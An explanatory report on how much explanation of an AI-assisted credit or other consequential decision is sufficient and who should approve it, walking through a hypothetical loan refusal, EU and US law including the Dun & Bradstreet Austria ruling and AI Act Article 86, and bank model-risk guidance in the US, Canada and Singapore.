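# What counts as a sufficient explanation of an AI decision, and who should sign it off

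## What has to be explained, to whom, and what a sign-off approves

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why an automated system, or a person relying on one, reached a result. Lenders, employers and public bodies use these systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, and the people they turn down often have a legal right to an explanation. Computer scientists have developed methods for producing explanations, and banks have developed procedures for approving the models behind the decisions. However, no single rule defines how much explanation is enough or who has the authority to approve it. The rules and methods are most developed in consumer credit.

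A hypothetical applicant asks a lender for $8,000. The lender takes her income from the application form and her borrowing history from a credit bureau. A statistical model uses the history to estimate that she has a 25% chance of missing a payment in the next year. The lender turns down anyone above 20%. It also has a policy rule against lending to people whose debt repayments take more than 45% of their income. An employee looks over the file, sees no reason to overrule the system, and sends the refusal.

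The applicant wants to know whether the lender had her facts right, and what she could dispute or change. The employee had a few minutes with the file and needed to see whether this was a case the model handles badly. A model validator checks, independently of the developers, whether a model works as intended and where its limits lie. Validators need to know the model's assumptions, its data and how it behaves across the whole range of borrowers, so the reasons for one applicant's refusal are of little use to them. A regulator mainly wants to know whether the lender's thousands of refusals rested on lawful reasons, and whether its managers understand the models they rely on. If the applicant sues, a judge has to establish what produced this one refusal, using records that the applicant's expert can test.

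Developers, data providers, auditors and policy makers may also ask for explanations. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers their objectives too. It ties explainability to what "a given human audience" can comprehend, so a system can't be called explainable until someone names the audience.

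### The decision and the model's output

In this case, the model's output is 25% and the decision is the refusal. The data, the model, the 20% threshold, the policy rules and the employee all contributed to the refusal, and any of them could be the real reason for it.

If the applicant's repayments take half her income, the 45% rule would have stopped the loan whatever the model estimated. A letter listing the factors that raised her score would then describe the model correctly but give the wrong reason for the refusal. If the credit bureau has put another person's unpaid debt on her file, the model did what its developers intended, but with false information. The threshold is a business choice about how much risk to accept. She would have had the loan with a 30% threshold, and no analysis of the model will show why the lender chose 20%.

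Published documents draw the boundary in different places. For Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the "output" of a loan system is the approval or denial itself, and the "process" takes in the design, data and workflow underneath. US bank supervisors draw a narrower line. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into estimates by applying statistical, economic or financial theories. The definition leaves out deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them. A validation report on the scoring model may therefore omit the 45% rule entirely, and a lender that has validated its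 model has not thereby validated its decisions. (The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, and its authors describe it as unenforceable.)

### Explainability, interpretability and kinds of explanation

"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no settled meanings. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, defines explainability as how far one can explain a model's output to a person, and interpretability as how far a person can understand the model's inner workings. Under these definitions, explainability concerns why the model produced an output, and interpretability concerns how it did so. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that the institute is now revising, instead assigns "how" to explainability and "why" to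 interpretability.

Sources also disagree about which property implies the other. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues hold that inherently interpretable models are explainable, but that explainable models are not necessarily interpretable. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, whom they cite, hold the opposite in *Explaining Explanations* (2018): explainable models are interpretable, but interpretable models are not always explainable. Gilpin and colleagues ask more of an explainable model, which must also be able to answer questions and stand up to an audit. *In Terms of Explainability*, published in August 2026, still tries to merge the competing definitions into one. Official definitions can also lapse. A 2021 handbook for US bank examiners defined explainability by what bank personnel reasonably understand, but the agencies withdrew that handbook in April, according to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *Agencies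 Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Anyone about to sign a statement that a system is "explainable" should first find out whose definition it uses. The Financial Stability Institute's definition is more convenient for credit, since applicants usually want to know why a decision was made.

Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them directly. These are inherently interpretable models, and a small decision tree is one example: if the applicant has had a debt sent to collectors in the past two years, refuse; otherwise check her income. Logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, is another. Suppose the lender's model, with *p* as the chance of a missed payment, is

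log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −4 + 0.6 × (missed payments) + 0.02 × (percentage of credit limit in use).

The applicant has missed two payments and uses 85% of her limit, so the right-hand side is −4 + 1.2 + 1.7 = −1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 25%. Phillips and colleagues point out that a regression of this kind gives both a global and a local explanation. The coefficients are the global explanation, because they describe how the model behaves for everyone. The amounts they add in her case, 1.2 for the missed payments and 1.7 for the credit in use, are the local explanation, because they account for one output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators care more about global explanations, while individual customers care more about local ones.

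Now suppose the lender replaces the regression with a neural network that has many thousands of parameters. Nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from the network, so the lender has to compute them afterwards with a separate method, which produces a post-hoc explanation. One type, the counterfactual, describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the result. In the regression above, the applicant would have come in just under the threshold if she had been using 70% of her limit instead of 85%. The lender can search for a similar statement about the network by trying altered inputs. A counterfactual covers only the model, so if the 45% rule also applied to her, she could pay down her card and the lender might still refuse. Other post-hoc methods fit a simple model that imitates the complex one, and their explanations are usually approximations.

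The line between readable and unreadable models is less firm than these examples suggest. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research on cognitive load that found people can follow only about seven rules or nodes. A decision tree with five hundred branches is by definition inherently interpretable, but an employee with a few minutes per file will not be able to follow it.

### When an explanation is sufficient

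Software engineers have come to view a system as explainable only in certain aspects and to certain groups of people. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) treats explainability this way, and *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) uses a similar definition, in which some body of information enables an addressee to understand a named aspect of the system.

Understanding is hard to observe, however, and a lender or a court needs something it can check. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, propose judging an explanation by the task it is supposed to support. If doctors are to use it for diagnosis, the test is whether they diagnose better with it. They also expect needs to vary with the recipient's expertise and the time available, so the standard depends on both the task and the recipient. An explanation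 also has to match what actually produced the result and be complete enough. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, distinguish this descriptive accuracy from the accuracy of the model's predictions, and judge relevance by the human audience. Gilpin and colleagues call an explanation more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations.

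Put together, these ideas give a working test. An explanation is sufficient when it is accurate and complete enough for a named recipient to do a named thing. To apply the test, someone has to settle four points:

- for whom the explanation is meant;
- for what act, such as contesting a refusal or validating a model;
- how accurate it must be;
- how complete it must be.

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender can accurately explain a mistaken refusal, and if the mistake is in the credit bureau's file, that explanation is what the applicant needs. There is also no obvious point at which an explanation is complete enough. Gilpin and colleagues note that one can always explain a neural network completely by revealing every parameter and operation, and that a well-known image classifier has about 50 million parameters. No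 applicant could use such a disclosure. Gilpin and colleagues also call it unethical to simplify a description to win trust when users cannot understand the simplified description's limitations.

The refusal letter shows how one explanation can both pass and fail. Suppose it gives two reasons, "proportion of credit limit in use" and "missed payments", and these were the two factors that raised the applicant's score most. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, requires in its official commentary on the credit rules that the stated reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The letter passes on those points. The applicant can check the missed payments against her own records and dispute them if they are wrong.

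Under the April 2026 guidance, a validator examines the model's design, assumptions, choice of data and testing, sometimes with the help of interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. The two phrases in the letter give the validator no information about any of these. A judge deciding whether the two reasons were the true ones would also need the inputs, the version of the model and the record of which rules applied. The validator's file would be just as inadequate for applicants, since few could find their own case in it.

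Even for one recipient, what counts as a sufficient explanation can depend on what the recipient has to do with it. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge five hypothetical credit decisions and paid them for each correct answer. Three of the decisions were wrongful refusals. In one the algorithm had false data about the applicant, in another it relied on a single factor, and in the third it ignored relevant information such as an income of £280,000. Participants saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The plainest listed all the data available to the algorithm without indicating which data mattered. The fullest gave the factors the algorithm considered, their importance and the exact decision rule.

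| | Plainest explanation | Fullest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thought the information sufficient | 62% | 78% |
| Challenged the refusal based on false data | 92% | 92% |
| Challenged the reliance on one factor | 77% | 59% |
| Challenged the failure to consider relevant factors | 51% | 31% |

The fullest explanation worked as well as the plainest for catching false data but much worse for contesting the algorithm's logic. Its readers were still more satisfied with it. Belton and colleagues suggest that a stated rule may lead people to check whether the algorithm followed it and forget to ask whether the rule makes sense. They used a simplified algorithm and invented applicants, and they warn that the results may not carry over to other settings. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat customers' reports that an explanation was clear as proof that it was sufficient.

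### Four things called sign-off

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect that a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable will often get the answer "yes, to a certain extent", and that the acceptable extent depends on the context and the assessor. Somebody therefore has to decide what extent is enough, and somebody has to be accountable for the claim that a system reaches it. A sign-off is a recorded approval by a named person who is accountable for a stated claim. People use the word for at least four acts, and even apply it to a court's ruling, which is not an approval.

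| Act | The claim, in the loan example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the standard | Refused applicants must receive the main reasons, in terms they can check | Whether any system meets the standard |
| Approving a system against it | This model and this way of writing letters meet the standard | Whether every letter is right |
| Attesting to an outsider | The lender's refusals carry accurate reasons | Whether the outsider should believe it |
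| Ruling on a dispute | The letter to this applicant did, or did not, satisfy the law | Whether other applicants' letters do |

The first two are internal, and merging them can be a serious mistake. If the people who approve the system also decide, at the same meeting, what counts as good enough, they will tend to set the standard at whatever the system already does. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that regulators require firms to set explainability standards for each relevant use. Approval of a particular system then draws on validation. According to the Federal Reserve, validation generally comes before a model's first use, although an urgent business need may justify earlier use under tighter controls. Which officer should hold which approval is a separate matter of internal organisation.

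An attestation is a claim made to someone outside the organisation, whether a regulator, an auditor or a business customer, and it can be no more reliable than the signatory's knowledge. That knowledge is often limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which half of the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it relied on other companies' models. A lender in that position can honestly attest to the tests it ran and the documents it received, but not to how the model works.

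The lender cannot issue a court ruling, and its own approvals cannot prevent one. If the 45% rule stopped the applicant's loan but the letter blamed her missed payments, a court could find against the lender even if the right people had signed the standard, the system approval and the statement to the regulator.

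## What the law requires the affected person to be told

The law that entitles a refused loan applicant to an explanation depends on where she lives and how the lender reached its decision. EU data protection law entitles her to an explanation when a machine made the decision, while US credit law entitles her to reasons for a refusal whether a machine or a loan officer made it. The EU's AI Act and new rules in Colorado and California add other duties, most of which had little practical effect as of December 2026.

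These rules are supposed to help people catch mistakes, but a lender can make more than one kind. It may have relied on false data, such as another person's unpaid debt. It may have given the wrong reason, for example by citing missed payments when the 45% rule stopped the loan. Or it may have reasoned poorly, by giving great weight to something that has little to do with whether she will repay. An explanation can reveal one of these mistakes without revealing the others.

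### A refused phone contract in Vienna

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years lawyers disagreed over whether this entitled people to an explanation of their own case or only a general description of the system. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble.

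The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, considered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer, called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more. It had already sent her a score, with the comment that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not enable her to understand how the score was produced, and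 that the company should at least have explained properly why it could not say more.

That judgment became final, but CK still received nothing. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and the city refused on the ground that the company had done enough, although it had provided no new information since the judgment. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what the company must hand over. The judges thought that only an expert could answer this, so they appointed one. The expert's list of minimum information had four items:

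- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, for instance the bounds of an age band.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. She could use them to test whether the formula she had received was the one in use.

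The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was false. It reasoned that the right of access would be useless if nobody could verify what a company disclosed, since any company could supply incorrect information. In February 2022 it referred the case to the Court of Justice, which gave judgment on 27 February 2025.

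Although the phone company had turned CK down, the credit agency owed her an explanation because of an earlier ruling, *SCHUFA* (December 2023). The Court had held in that case that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if the agency's customer draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter a contract.

### What counts as meaningful information

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information should be useful, the Romanian that it should be relevant, and the Spanish and Polish that it should be important. The Court treated these senses as complementary. It then reasoned that a person facing an automated decision needs the information mainly to express her point of view and contest the result, and that she cannot do either properly without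 understanding the reasons. The Court concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result it produced in her case.

Paragraph 58 of the judgment describes the content as the "procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result. The company must explain these in a concise, intelligible and easily accessible form. Neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough (paragraph 59). The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the processing does not relieve the company of its duty to explain (paragraph 61). For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62), which is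 a counterfactual explanation.

The Court thus identified who the explanation is for and what that person should be able to do with it, as the working test for a sufficient explanation requires. It rejected both too little detail and too much. It objected to formulas because ordinary people would not follow them. The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment suggests another objection, because seeing the exact decision rule made people less likely to challenge poor reasoning.

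Suppose the $8,000 loan applicant lived in Vienna and the lender's process was fully automated. The lender could tell her that it used her two missed payments and her use of 85% of her credit limit to estimate a 25% chance that she would miss a payment. It could add that she would have come in just under the 20% threshold if she had been using 70% of her limit. If one of the missed payments was somebody else's, she could spot the error. With that error corrected, the regression in the previous section gives a probability of about 15%, and she would pass.

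The counterfactual alone would have been much less useful to her, because she would have learned that she should pay down her card, but the false missed payment would have stayed on her file. The Court dealt with this by pointing to a separate right in the opening words of Article 15(1), which entitle her to see the personal data itself and check that it is correct. A company's explanation of its logic does not also have to enable her to check the data, so she should ask for both the explanation and the data.

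Counterfactuals are better at exposing poor reasoning. If a company told a customer that a different address or date of birth would have secured the contract, she would know what to object to. But the company can choose which change to mention, and the judgment sets no rule for choosing. An applicant whose age and card balance both counted against her might hear only about the balance.

### Who can check that the explanation is true

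The Vienna court also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to verify its accuracy herself. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg did not go that far. If Dun & Bradstreet withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK can obtain it as her own personal data. If that profile differs from the favourable score, the company must explain the difference and describe how it arrived at the result the operator actually used.

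The Court did not address the expert's four items individually. CK's data falls under the ordinary right of access. The formula alone would not be a sufficient explanation, but the judgment does not prevent a company from attaching it to one. The list of scores is a harder case because it could reveal other people's personal data and because Dun & Bradstreet regarded its method as a trade secret.

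The Court of Justice held that a company that believes an explanation would disclose trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a member state cannot fix the result in advance (paragraphs 74 to 76).

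Under this arrangement, a court can compare the explanation with the formula and with other people's scores, which CK could not do. The court can therefore catch a wrong reason, but only if the affected person is willing to complain and wait. More than five years passed between the final Austrian judgment and the ruling in Luxembourg, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

There are two further limits. The duty concerns decisions that fall under Article 22, so a lender may escape it if an employee really does weigh each file and the score does not largely settle the matter. A credit agency can also explain only its own score. It would not know about the lender's 45% rule, and an applicant could receive an accurate explanation from the agency without learning why she was refused. (The law here may change again. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new wording for Article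 22.)

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is wider on these points. *Article 86*, from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and takes the decision. In the loan case that is the lender, even if another company built the model. The lender must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the process and the "main elements" of the decision.

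Article 86 covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output, even if they are not fully automated, so it can apply when an employee has looked over the applicant's file. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must also be listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act. That list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as well as many used in recruitment, education and public benefits. It also includes systems for running critical infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes these.

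The requirement to explain the system's role should help the applicant catch a wrong reason. A lender that applied the 45% rule would have to tell her that the rule stopped the loan and that the model's estimate played little or no part. The article is less useful for catching false data, because it mentions neither the inputs nor their values, and she would still need the GDPR to see those. The article also sets no deadline for the lender's reply.

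The Article 86 right has two exceptions. First, EU law, or national law that complies with it, may restrict the right for particular uses. Second, the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere, and Article 15 of the GDPR now provides it for fully automated decisions. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it is overshadowed by the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. That is fair for fully automated decisions, but many lenders and employers keep a person in the process, and Article 86 may then be the only one of the two rights that clearly applies.

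### Whether Article 86 is in force

The high-risk rules in the AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027.

The postponement applies only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general timetable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, so Article 86 formally already applies.

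In practice, the right to an explanation in Article 86 probably has nothing to apply to yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. The European Commission told member states in December 2025, while the amendment was still a proposal, that Article 86 may already apply but has no practical effect because no system yet counts as high-risk (slides, *AI Omnibus Q&A session*, 2025). The final regulation dropped the proposal's flexible starting date but postponed the same three sections, so the reasoning still holds.

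A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III" and that the list already exists. This reading is weaker because the article also requires the system to be high-risk, and only Article 6 classifies the listed systems as high-risk. But the slides do not bind a court. Until a court rules, a lender can reasonably plan for 2 December 2027, but should not tell customers that the article is not yet law.

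Many existing systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. Under the amended Article 111(2), if a high-risk system is on the market or in service before the high-risk rules begin, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the preamble, the date of the first unit decides this, so the same exemption covers later units of the same type and model. A bank that installs a scoring system in November 2027 and leaves its design alone might therefore never owe an applicant an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so people claiming benefits are better protected than people applying for loans.

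### Principal reasons under US credit law

US lenders have had to give reasons for certain credit decisions since 1976, when Congress added the duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the federal law against discrimination in lending. Regulation B contains the details, mainly in section 1002.9. The duty applies whether or not the decision is automated. It arises when a lender takes "adverse action", which includes refusing credit on substantially the terms the applicant requested. If the lender offers the applicant $5,000 instead of $8,000 and she accepts, there is no adverse action and she has no right to reasons.

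A lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it can include the reasons in that notice or tell her that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to reply. An applicant who ignores the notice may therefore never learn why she was refused.

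Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. The lender may not say merely that the refusal was based on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary says the reasons must be accurate and must include every factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

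Under the commentary, a lender that refuses an application because of a factor that triggers automatic denial must also disclose that specific factor. The hypothetical letter therefore doesn't comply, because it cites missed payments when the 45% rule stopped the loan. It should have said that the applicant's repayments were too high for her income, and no analysis of the scoring model can make it compliant. Choosing the principal reasons is harder when many factors contributed to a score, and Regulation B lets the lender choose among methods for doing so.

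The applicant still receives little information. Since the lender need not explain how a factor counted, the commentary lets it write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A lender that gives "missed payments" as a reason need not say how many it counted. An applicant with one real missed payment and one false one would therefore find nothing surprising in the letter, whereas in Vienna she could have asked for the number.

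The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills this gap. When a lender bases a refusal on a credit report, it must name the credit bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors. She has 60 days to request the copy. Once she disputes an item, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate. The two notices work well together when the report contains false data, because she can use the stated reason to find the wrong entry. They do not help if the lender got the false data elsewhere or made the error itself when typing in the data.

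She would have more trouble detecting a wrong reason. Two plausible phrases in a letter look the same whether or not they are true, and ECOA gives her no general right to inspect the model or have a person reconsider her case. She can complain to a regulator or sue, and a court can then order the lender to produce its records. Poor reasoning is harder still to challenge. If she learns that the age of her car counted against her, she can object, but the lender has met its duty to give reasons by telling her.

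### Models that nobody can explain

The duty to give accurate reasons is hard to meet when a lender's model is too complex for its own staff to understand. In Circular 2022-03, issued in May 2022, the CFPB said that lenders still had to state specific reasons even when the complexity of their algorithms prevented them from identifying those reasons accurately. A lender could not use the complexity or opacity of its technology as a defense.

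Circular 2022-03 no longer has any official standing. The CFPB withdrew it, along with 66 other guidance documents, in a Federal Register notice published on 12 May 2025.

The CFPB's withdrawal of the circular did not remove the duty to give reasons, because the circular only interpreted a duty that already existed. ECOA still requires specific reasons and Regulation B still requires the principal ones, with no exception in either for complex models. A lender that cannot identify the factors behind a refusal cannot send an accurate statement of reasons, and sending an inaccurate one also breaks the rule. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's public warning that it would not accept a model's complexity as an excuse. The position is firmer for European companies, because the Court of Justice has ruled that complexity is no excuse.

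### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. Senate Bill 26-189 replaces that law and is due to come into force on 1 January 2027. In outline, the new act covers technology that materially influences an important decision about a person, such as one on credit, employment or housing. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then ask for more information, correct inaccurate personal data and seek a review by a human. Colorado has revised these rules repeatedly and could delay them again, so a lender should check this outline against the text in force before designing a notice around it.

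Like Article 86, the Colorado duty emphasizes the technology's role. It would help the applicant discover that a policy rule, not the model, had stopped her loan. But a description of the technology's role would not by itself reveal that a missed payment had been recorded in error. The right to correct data is more likely to help with such an error, provided she asks what data the lender used.

California's privacy agency completed its regulations on automated decision-making technology in September 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A business has to explain a decision only if the person affected asks. It must then tell her in plain language why it used the technology, what the outcome was, and how it used the technology's output to reach the decision. It must also tell her enough about the logic for her to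 understand how the technology processed her personal information to produce that output, which may include the parameters behind it. The business usually has 45 days to respond and can extend this by another 45. It does not have to reveal trade secrets, and nobody outside the business automatically reviews its claim that something is a trade secret, whereas under the GDPR an authority or court would.

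This appears to be one of the more useful explanations for spotting errors, because it links the person's own information to the output and the output to the decision. However, the rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not cover a business if a person who knows how to interpret the output reviews it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves whatever the screen shows would not meet that test.

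The other limit, which is especially important for credit, is that California's privacy act exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial privacy law, and largely exempts credit reporting. These exemptions cover most of what a lender knows about someone applying for a personal loan. Although the regulations list lending among the significant decisions, a refused loan applicant will usually have to rely on Regulation B. The regulations are more likely to help someone turned down for a job or an apartment.

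### The duties side by side

The table gives the position as of December 2026.

| Rule | Trigger | What the person must receive | Deadline | Her next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 (in force) | Her request, after a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in intelligible form | One month from the request; two more if it is complex | Correct the data, contest the decision, or complain to the authority or a court |
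| AI Act, Article 86 (formally applicable; probably no practical effect before 2 December 2027) | Her request, after a significant decision based on the output of a high-risk system | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | None stated | Use the explanation to contest the decision under other laws, or complain to the supervisory authority |
| ECOA and Regulation B (in force) | A refusal of credit or other adverse action, automated or not | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days from a completed application; if she has to ask, 30 days from her request | Check her credit report, dispute errors, reapply, complain or sue |
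| Colorado SB 26-189 (due 1 January 2027) | An adverse outcome that the technology materially influenced | A plain-language description of the decision and the technology's part in it | 30 days from the adverse outcome | Ask for more information, correct data, seek human review |
| California's automated decision-making rules (compliance by 1 January 2027 for existing uses) | Her request, after a significant decision with no real human involvement | The purpose, the logic as applied to her, the outcome and how the output led to it | 45 days from the request; 45 more with notice | Correct the data, or complain to the privacy agency |

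## Writing a standard that a system can pass or fail

Before anyone can test whether a refusal letter is "meaningful", someone has to write down what the letter must contain, how to check it and what result counts as a failure. US credit law partly does this by requiring accurate principal reasons, but neither Congress nor the regulator set a limit on how often a lender's method may pick the wrong reasons before the lender has to stop using it.

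Legislators state a duty and regulators interpret it. Standards bodies are then supposed to supply the technical detail, and the organisation that uses the system writes whatever is still missing, which at the end of 2026 is most of the standard.

### What regulators and standards bodies have settled

*Guideline E-23* sets out how Canada's federal supervisor of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), expects them to manage their models. OSFI published the final version on 11 September 2025, according to the law firm Blakes' bulletin *OSFI Releases Final Guideline E-23 for Model Risk Management and AI Use*. The guideline takes effect on 1 May 2027.

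Under OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, an institution writes its own explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and the possible effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then checks that the outputs are "appropriately explainable" for the intended use. Firms asked for more guidance on explainability during the consultation, and according to the accompanying letter, OSFI added some at each stage of a model's life. An institution therefore knows when to consider explainability, but still has to decide how much to require. If its requirement is vague, the reviewer has no standard for failing a model.

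E-23 covers more of the decision than the US guidance does. OSFI's definition of a model includes methods built on "judgmental assumptions", so the hypothetical lender's 45% rule could arguably count as a model. OSFI may also set minimum standards. *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reports that OSFI is considering an AI "safety code" for banks. OSFI has no draft yet, and its main worries are cyberattacks and autonomous agents.

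Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, but firms may tailor their approach to their own risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives the start dates as 7 October 2027 for the expectations on oversight and risk management systems, and a year later for those on life cycle controls. MAS's consultation draft placed explainability among the life cycle controls, so the explainability expectations probably start in October 2028. Institutions remain accountable for AI supplied by other companies, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

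The European Union chose to rely on technical standards to support the AI Act. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them by the end of April 2025. The two organisations missed that deadline and later ones. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a system that is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. But a quality management standard deals with how a company organises its work, including its procedures, responsibilities and records. A provider could satisfy it by documenting a procedure for explanations, even if the explanations were poor.

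Article 13 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output. Europe has no transparency standard, so there is no agreed way to measure "enough", including which explanation methods are acceptable, how closely an explanation must match the model's behaviour, and how much error is tolerable. A lender that finds its supplier's documentation inadequate therefore has no common measure to cite. The international specification on explainability from ISO and IEC describes objectives and approaches but doesn't set a pass mark.

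Finishing the European standards would not settle what explanation applicants must receive. The presumption of conformity covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Chapter III of the Act, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to another chapter. Courts will probably have to decide what "main elements of the decision" means.

### What sets the required level

A lender writing its own standard has to decide how demanding to make it. OSFI and the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, held workshops on this with banks, regulators and academics. In the Financial Industry Forum on Artificial Intelligence's *A Canadian Perspective on Responsible AI* (2023), which reports the discussions and is not OSFI guidance, all the participants agreed that the level depends on several factors, including these four:

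- what needs explaining, from one prediction to the whole model, including how far AI contributed to the final decision;
- who needs the explanation;
- how important the use is;
- how complex the model is.

A lender that refuses a loan has to explain the refusal to the applicant. Importance is harder to judge, because it depends on whose interests count. An $8,000 loan is trivial to a bank but may be vital to the applicant. The forum's participants put credit decisions in the same high class as measuring a bank's capital, well above chatbots and marketing. OSFI's risk ratings can mix the two perspectives, because they draw on both the size of the portfolio and the effect on customers. A small loan product could therefore get a low rating even though each refusal does serious harm, so the rating alone should not determine how strict the standard for explanations to applicants is.

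Complexity is the most difficult factor. The forum's report raises the possibility that some models are too complex to explain and so unsuitable for certain uses. But many participants were comfortable with opaque models as long as controls kept the models within set limits. Participants also disagreed about how much accuracy a lender loses by choosing a model that people can understand. Some thought better data would close the accuracy gap.

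Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would match the explanation to the use and its risk. They expect the highest standards where a firm must justify a decision to customers or regulators, or where a wrong output could do serious harm. Firms could base this on the risk ratings they already give their models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it ironic that complexity raises a model's rating, and a higher rating brings more intensive requirements, so explainability matters most for the models that are hardest to explain.

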